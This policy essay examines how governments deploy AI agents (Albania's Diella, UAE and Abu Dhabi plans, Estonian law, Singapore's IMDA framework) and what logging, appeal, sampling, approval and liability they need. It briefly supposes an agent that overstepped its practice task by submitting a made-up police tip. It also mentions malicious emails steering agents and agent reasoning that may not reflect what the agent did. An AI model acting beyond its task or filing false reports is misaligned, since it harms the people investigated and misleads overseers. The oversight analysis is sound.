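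Wrong advice is harder to trace, because people the assistant wrongly discourages from applying have no refusal to appeal. The only evidence is the conversation, and an investigator would need to know which model version and instructions produced the answer. Complaints are therefore a poor measure of how well such an assistant works. The better test is for the ministry to regularly ask it questions with known answers and publish its error rate.

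### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in early 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's online portal, where it helped people obtain official documents. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet, with responsibility for public procurement. He said that decisions on tenders would move from the ministries to Diella step by step and that this would make tenders completely free of corruption.

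An assistant that finds birth certificates has little in common with one that awards road contracts, even if they share a name. As a procurement decision-maker, Diella would exercise state powers in a field where a single decision can be worth millions. The appointment itself did not give the software the ability to make such decisions, and it does not show how much of a tender officials still handle.

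The Albanian president's decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, the virtual minister. This responsibility is political, so parliament can question him about Diella, but a losing bidder still would not know which official misread a document. For an individual tender, the natural party to hold responsible is the public body making the purchase, because it signs the contract.

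The opposition called Diella's appointment unconstitutional, disputing whether software can be a minister. A ruling on that question would not have shown whether Diella evaluates tender bids correctly.

Bidders can challenge an outcome much more easily than most people in the Dutch or Swedish cases. They know that they lost, they have lawyers, and a contract is worth the cost of a dispute. Albania also has a Public Procurement Commission that hears their complaints. Suppose three firms bid to resurface a road, and the software excludes the cheapest bid because it misreads the expiry date on the firm's insurance certificate. The firm can produce the certificate. But to find out whether the same mistake affected other tenders, the commission would need a record of the documents the software read, the criteria it applied and anything officials changed afterwards.

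A more basic problem with Rama's promise to remove corruption is that an official can help a friend's company win without falsifying the scores. The official can write the tender so that only that company qualifies, for example by requiring a machine that no competitor owns. Software that evaluates the bids impartially will then choose the friend's company, and its log will show no fault in the evaluation. A useful log would have to start by recording who wrote the requirements and why.

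### The Emirates' plans

The United Arab Emirates has announced agents and other AI systems at several levels of government. In 2025 the federal government said it would use AI to help draft and review laws, and that a "National AI System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. Despite its title, the system prepares work for officials. Ministers still make the decisions and are answerable for the result. As with any persuasive draft, officials may accept mistakes in what the AI writes, but a mistake in a draft law can affect everyone in the country.

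Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, has gone further with individual services. It plans to become an "AI-native" government by 2027 and has budgeted 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) for its digital strategy. Its targets, which include automating all government processes and introducing more than 200 AI solutions, measure the extent of automation but not the accuracy of the results.

In October 2025 Abu Dhabi presented AutoGov, a function of its public services app, TAMM. It takes over recurring chores, such as renewing a licence or paying a bill, so residents don't have to remember them. Like Kadri's agent, it acts for the resident, but the government that runs it also issues the licence and collects the money.

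Automatic payment is usually convenient for everyone, but it can hide a mistake in the bill. Suppose a shop owner's licence fee rises from 1,000 to 1,500 dirhams because someone entered the wrong type of business. An owner who pays by hand may notice the increase and ask about it. If the payment is automatic, the owner may find out a year later or not at all. An independent agent could compare the fee with last year's and file a complaint, but a government has less reason to build an agent that disputes its own bills.

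It would be more useful to know who is liable for an agent's mistake, what the logs contain and how residents can see them than to know how many AI systems these plans include. Public announcements have focused instead on speed and convenience, and offer little evidence on whether anyone has successfully challenged a result. A lack of known disputes would be weak evidence that the results were correct, since people rarely contest payments they have not noticed.

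### False reports from software

Agents can also contact public agencies without a citizen sending them. Suppose a software company tests an agent on live websites and tells it to practise filling in forms. The agent finds a police site that takes tips about unsolved crimes and submits a made-up tip.

Spam filters might catch the tip, but not reliably. They work best on messages that look odd or arrive in bulk, and a language model can easily write a single, fluent tip with a plausible name and address. A stricter filter would stop more of these messages but would also discard more tips from nervous or confused witnesses.

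An agency also cannot rely on the sender to warn it quickly. The company might not check what its agent did until weeks later, and a private user whose agent misunderstands an instruction may never learn that it filled in a police form. Estonia's agent code would not help, because an agent that goes beyond its task has no reason to give a code. Requiring a code from everyone who uses a tip line would also drive away witnesses who need to remain anonymous.

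Public agencies that accept anonymous reports should therefore assume that some come from software, without any person making the allegation. This applies beyond police work, since Danish benefit authorities and the Finnish tax administration also receive tips. If an invented tip is enough to open an investigation, a family may have to hand over bank statements because of something no human alleged. An official can prevent this by first looking for one independent fact that supports the tip, although this slightly delays action on true tips.

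Forms that require a login carry a different risk, because a false application arrives under a real person's name and the log appears to prove that the person sent it. An agency could then stop a benefit based on what looks like the claimant's own statement. Asking the claimant through another channel to confirm an unusual change would catch many of these errors. Blocking all software would be simpler, but it would also shut out people who need it to fill in the form, including some with disabilities.

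## What appeal, logging, review and liability need when agents act

Maria, the housing allowance claimant who earns €1,400 a month and pays €600 in rent, should receive €320. Suppose her agency has an AI agent that reviews existing awards and can change them. The agent reads her household, lease and wage data from three registers. The population register lists her sister at the same address, so the agent emails the landlord to ask who pays the rent. He answers, "600 as always, half comes from the sister now." The agent concludes that the sisters share the flat and that Maria's rent is €300. It recalculates the allowance as 80% of €300, minus €80, and cuts her payment to €160.

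In fact, the sister moved abroad last year and never updated her address. She is lending Maria half the rent while Maria pays off a dentist's bill, and Maria still owes the full €600.

| What the agent does | Is it a decision? | What Maria can challenge under existing law |
|---|---|---|
| Reads three registers | No | She can have wrong data about herself corrected under the GDPR |
| Picks her award for further enquiries | No, though it resembles risk selection | Probably nothing, unless the enquiry itself seriously affects her |
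| Emails the landlord | No | She can complain to the data protection authority if the email revealed more than necessary |
| Takes the reply to mean that she pays €300 | Not formally, though it settles the outcome | Usually only as part of an appeal against the cut |
| Cuts the payment | Yes | She can object and appeal, and demand that a human look at the case |

Finland's general law would not let this agent decide, because the agent doesn't follow rules that a person wrote in advance. Estonia's 2026 law might, because the agency has no discretion over the allowance. But according to Pilving's summary of the forest permits case, the Supreme Court required a system's data to be correct and up to date, and reserved complex or atypical cases for an official. Maria's case was atypical, but the agent treated it as solved.

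One opinion on the Estonian bill, *Arvamus Haldusmenetluse seaduse muutmise seaduse eelnoule*, disputes that an automated decision is equivalent to an official's. An official decides which legal categories the facts fall under, weighs the facts and explains why some mattered and others did not. A language model can write text that looks like this explanation, so its mistakes are harder to spot than those of a program that only outputs a figure.

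### What the log has to contain

An official who handles Maria's objection has to find out how the agent got from the landlord's email to €160. A log of register queries, such as X-Road's, would not show this. The log needs:

- the exact version of the model and its settings
- the agent's full instructions, including anything it had stored from earlier cases
- the data as the agent read them at the time, including the whole email
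- each action, the legal basis and permission for it, and whether the agent acted alone or for a named official

The instructions might show, for example, that someone had told the agent to split the rent equally whenever two adults share an address. The agency would then have to correct that instruction rather than a misreading.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends giving every agent its own identity, tied to a responsible person or department, and recording the capacity in which it acts. It also recommends that nobody be able to delete records of an agent's failures from the logs.

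The official cannot prove whether the first result of €160 was right by giving the agent the same claim again. Language models choose their words partly at random, the supplier may have replaced the model, and the population register may have changed, so a second run could produce €320 even if the first was right.

With the stored email and the same model, the agency could repeat the interpretation 100 times, which would give the official more information than a single rerun. If the agent put Maria's rent at €300 in 60 runs and €600 in 40, her allowance depended largely on chance, and the agency should have asked her. IMDA recommends repeated runs for testing agents before launch, but they would be just as useful in an appeal.

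A log can also include the reasoning an agent writes down as it works. Google and three Singaporean public bodies tested whether an agent that helps people apply for social assistance would leave irrelevant personal details out of the form. In a significant number of cases, it included them. In its written reasoning, it sometimes considered the details relevant or presumed that it had to pass on everything it had. Such reasoning is useful for improving an agent's instructions, but IMDA also warns that it may not faithfully explain what the agent did. An official should use it to decide what to check, and rely on the recorded data and actions to establish what happened.

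Storing the log costs little, because if each case takes up 200 kilobytes, 200,000 cases need 40 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Privacy is a bigger concern, because the log now holds a landlord's email and details of a family loan. The agency should restrict access and delete the record once the time limits for appeals and damages claims have passed.

Agencies also need records about the system as a whole. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that US agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they use, covering its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. Agencies would still need the case log, because the dossier would show a court which model was running when Maria's payment fell but not what her landlord wrote.

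Caputo also wants the law to specify when a change of model amounts to a change in the rule it applies, and to require a new procedure when it does. This makes sense, since a new version that interprets "half comes from the sister" differently can affect as many people as a new guideline. An agency could test an update's effect by running a fixed set of old cases, including ambiguous emails, through both versions and counting the results that differ.

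### Hearing Maria before the cut

The agent could have avoided the error by sending Maria one message in which it quoted the landlord's reply, explained that it took the reply to mean she paid €300, and asked whether that was right. The quotation is important because it would let Maria see how the misunderstanding arose.

But if Maria received a notice for every register query, she would have trouble finding the one she needs to read. A workable rule would require notifying people when an agent obtains information about them from a third party or decides a doubtful fact against them.

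The agency should also keep paying €320 until Maria replies or the deadline passes. If she objects, it should keep paying until an official decides. Suppose that takes three months. If the cut was right, the agency has overpaid €480, which it can recover in instalments. But if the agency cuts the payment at once and is wrong, Maria is €480 short when her rent is due. The agency can bear a €480 loss far more easily than she can. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, stopping payments during an investigation helped create the debts that the agency then collected.

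Some people will object just to delay a justified cut, so an official could end the suspension in those cases or where there is good evidence of fraud. For a decision that benefits the applicant but may harm others, such as an Estonian felling permit, the agency should suspend the approval instead.

### Correcting the other cases

Even if the official restores Maria's €320, the agent may have misread other landlords' emails too. If an ordinary program makes a mistake, the agency can correct the faulty rule and recalculate every case. But an agent may have misread 60 emails in 60 different ways, so there may be no single rule to correct.

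The agency can instead search the log for every award that the agent cut after interpreting a free-text reply from a third party. Checking 200 such awards at half an hour each would take 100 hours. Officials should then pay the difference to everyone who received too little, whether or not they objected. Officials should also check whether the agent wrote its conclusion into a register, because other agencies may have used the wrong rent in their own decisions.

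The search will also find people who received too much. The agency can correct their future payments but should not reclaim money they accepted in good faith, because otherwise one person's successful objection could leave someone else in debt.

The countries covered here have taken only partial steps to find and correct other cases affected by the same error. Finland requires agencies to document an error's effects, and the Dutch government refunded students who had never appealed, but only through a political decision. A general rule could require any official who upholds an objection to an agent's decision to state whether the cause might have affected others and, if so, to start a search for them. The agency would publish the number of cases it found and corrected.

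### How many errors a sample finds

This kind of search starts only if somebody objects. Suppose the agency makes 200,000 decisions a year and 1% of them, or 2,000, are wrong. If 5% of the people affected by those errors object, 1,900 errors remain undiscovered.

Officials could also check 4,000 decisions drawn at random, which would contain about 40 errors or, allowing for chance, probably between 28 and 52. That is fewer than they would find through objections, but they could then estimate that the agent makes between 1,400 and 2,600 wrong decisions a year. They could not estimate this from objections alone, because nobody knows how many people received a wrong decision and did not object.

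A random sample is poor at finding errors concentrated in a small group. A sample of 40 would include only about four of the 200 claimants whose landlords sent ambiguous replies. If the agent got 60 of those 200 cases wrong, the sample would have roughly a 30% chance of containing none of the errors, and a single error among the 40 would hardly attract attention.

The agency can avoid this by sampling the group separately. In the last row of the table, officials check 100 of the email cases and 3,900 of the other cases, so the workload stays the same.

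| Method | Errors found | Errors found among the 200 email cases |
|---|---|---|
| Objections | 100 | About 3 |
| Random sample of 4,000 | About 40 | About 1 |
| Sample by group, 4,000 in total | About 68 | About 30 |

The agency would easily notice 30 errors in 100 files, but it has to weight the groups by size when it estimates the overall error rate. Otherwise, it would calculate a rate of 1.7% from the 68 errors instead of 1%.

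The agency must know which groups to sample. It can identify many of them from the log, such as cases where the agent wrote to a third party, disregarded a register entry, took unusually many steps, or gave different answers when rerun. It should also compare groups that discrimination law protects. Sampling will still miss groups that nobody has thought of, so officials should use the objections they receive to decide what to sample next.

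Sampling takes relatively more work in a small country. An agency with 20,000 decisions a year would have to check about 3,400 of them (17%) to measure its error rate as precisely as the larger agency does with 4,000 (2%). But its groups of unusual claimants are also smaller, so it could check all 20 of the email cases in a morning or two.

Objections may become much more common. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) predicts that agents acting for individuals may substantially increase demand for public services by making government easy to contact. If 2,000 of 200,000 claimants were wronged, and agents raised the share of them who object from 5% to 50%, officials would be alerted to 1,000 errors instead of 100. But if agents also objected for 3% of the other 198,000 claimants, officials would have to read 5,940 unfounded objections as well.

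### Approval beforehand or checks afterwards

The agency could instead require an official to approve each of the 200,000 decisions. An official who signs 200 proposals a day spends about two minutes and fifteen seconds on each, and at that pace the approvals would take 7,500 hours a year. Checking a sample of 4,000 decisions for half an hour each, long enough to ring a landlord, would take 2,000 hours. People catch errors poorly in experiments, so checking a sample is probably the better use of officials' time for most decisions, but it comes too late for someone who cannot wait for a correction.

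IMDA recommends human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual. It gives the example of Dayos, a software company that scores its IT helpdesk requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether it could be undone, and whether a human could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without approval, and a reviewer later checks some of them. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent isn't allowed to handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

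Benefit decisions are harder to sort this way. An employee knows at once if a password reset has failed, but a claimant whose first award is too low may never find out. The agency can repay a cut later, but that does not undo the harm if the claimant has already lost their flat.

For Maria's claim, the agent could read registers and make clear-cut awards without approval, and officials could check a sample of its work. The email to her landlord can't be undone, because he will then know that Maria receives a benefit. Approving each email would be tedious, but an official could approve one template that asks only for necessary information. If a cut to her benefit depends on interpreting someone's words, an official should have to approve it after Maria has had a chance to respond.

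The agency should build this limit into the payment system. IMDA advises against relying on instructions to restrict an agent where access controls can restrict it instead. If the agent has no permission to lower a payment, a badly worded instruction or a malicious email cannot make it do so. The Estonian Government wants people to be able to set similar limits on their own agents.

In *The Agentic State*, a white paper from a government technology centre in Berlin, Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025) propose a much bolder plan. Back-office agents would take in messy data, decide according to performance targets and "escalate only edge cases". They promise lower costs and full auditability, and expect services to become more personal, less consistent and less formulaic.

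Part of their diagnosis is convincing. In their example, a single mother without citizenship gives birth in another jurisdiction and has no secure housing. Fixed online services handle such cases badly, and an agent that could piece together the help she needs would be a real improvement.

The plan for the back office is weaker. An agent can escalate an edge case only if it recognises one, and Maria's agent treated its answer as clear. Performance targets could also encourage wrong decisions. If the agency measures closed cases or money saved, halving Maria's allowance counts as a success. Less consistency may be welcome in how an agency talks to people, but two claimants with the same rent and income should get the same allowance.

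The white paper does not cover AI governance, safety or ethics in depth. According to ComplexDiscovery, a later version with twelve layers and more than 20 contributors came out at the 2025 Tallinn Digital Summit. One reader's summary, *Vision Paper*, describes a governance layer that links agents' actions to authorised officials and includes appeal. This addresses an important omission, but appeal alone would reveal only 100 of the 2,000 errors.

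The United Arab Emirates has adopted a comparable ambition as policy. UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* announces that agentic AI must be used in half of government sectors, services and operations by 2028, including to make decisions. Gabriela Ramos, formerly of UNESCO, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, call the plan reckless in the Taipei Times (2026). They argue that:

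- an agent's mistake can affect thousands of people before anyone notices
- each step builds on the last, so the trail of causes is lost by the time the harm becomes visible
- citizens have to prove their innocence, and may get passed from one automated system to another

Their account of the Dutch scandal blames the software for too much, but these objections do not depend on that account. The first objection is right, although a good log also lets an agency correct thousands of cases at once. The second applies mainly to agents whose steps nobody recorded. The third is the hardest to answer with technology. Maria can probably use a lease and bank statements to prove that she owes €600, but she should not have to. The authority has the records, as in Gothenburg, so it should have to show that the landlord's email justified the cut.

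### A named owner, and who pays

Some scholars want to make AI agents legal persons that could be held liable. Shruti Rajagopalan, whose paper is excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), considers this neither necessary nor sufficient. Nonhuman legal persons, including Roman associations, companies, Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through people whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such person. Suing Maria's agent would be pointless unless someone had to pay on its behalf, and suing them directly would be simpler.

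Every agent needs a named owner within the agency. A title alone does not establish liability, as the Finnish tax administration's vaguely defined "process owners" showed. The owner needs specific duties, such as approving the agent's permissions, having its decisions sampled and acting on upheld objections, as well as the power to switch the agent off. Owners should answer for neglecting these duties but not for every mistake the agent makes, since sensible officials would otherwise refuse the job.

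Because model suppliers control things that the owner cannot, a contract should require them to announce changes in advance, let auditors test the model, and keep the old version available for as long as people can appeal against its decisions. IMDA advises organisations to set out each party's obligations in their contracts, ask for access logs and, if a supplier will not provide enough control, limit what they use the agent for or build their own.

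A country of 1.4 million people is a minor customer for a global AI company and may have to accept its standard terms. It could buy jointly with its neighbours, much as Estonia and Finland already develop X-Road together. Or it could download a model and run it itself. It could then keep the exact version used to decide Maria's case, but it would need staff to run and secure the model.

The agency should pay Maria first and resolve any dispute with the supplier afterwards, because she did not choose the model and cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model, the instructions or a register. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, would not help her against the supplier, because it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a benefit that was too low.

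The agency also cannot reasonably charge the supplier for the whole bill, because it owed Maria the missing €160 a month anyway. If the contract allows, it can claim the cost of finding and correcting the errors and any damages it had to pay, for example because a claimant was evicted.

### What governments have tried

Singapore has tested more of these ideas than most governments, but mainly on tasks that do not decide anyone's rights. GovTech, its government technology agency, introduced AI coding assistants in October 2025. At first only its own employees could use them, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It is now extending them to other agencies, with central logging and a list of approved tools. GovTech also found that constant approval requests wore people down, so it let the agents run some commands without approval in isolated environments.

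Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that the framework is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA wrote the framework for all kinds of organisations, most of which do not issue binding rulings. It recommends a human contact point for users dissatisfied with a decision, which is much less than a right of appeal. Maria might not count as a user, because she never dealt with the agent.

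Caputo's proposals remain untested. Under one of them, "deference to audit", courts would check whether an agency had audited its AI to a set standard, rather than defer to the agency's expertise. That could work for questions about a whole system, but an agent that is right 99% of the time would pass many audits and still be wrong about Maria, so a court should look at her landlord's email whatever the audit found.

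Agencies need no new technology to keep the old payment in place during an objection, and they could introduce this before they give agents any power to cut benefits. They have to build the log before they can search for similar cases.

Ilves and colleagues note that redesigning services for events such as the birth of a child cost Estonia millions of euros, and they expect agents to provide customised services at no marginal cost. Oversight still has a modest marginal cost. If an official's time costs €35 an hour, the 2,000 hours of sampling cost €70,000 a year, or 35 cents per decision. The Riigikogu gave the Eesti.ai programme more than 150 times that annual sampling cost in its 2026 supplementary budget.

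The logging system, the test cases and the lawyers drafting the contract cost about as much for 20,000 decisions as for 200,000, so they are harder for a small state to afford. Caputo points out that agencies can reuse one evaluation of a system across many decisions. Small states could also share test cases between agencies and with each other, though each state would have to adapt them to its own law and language.
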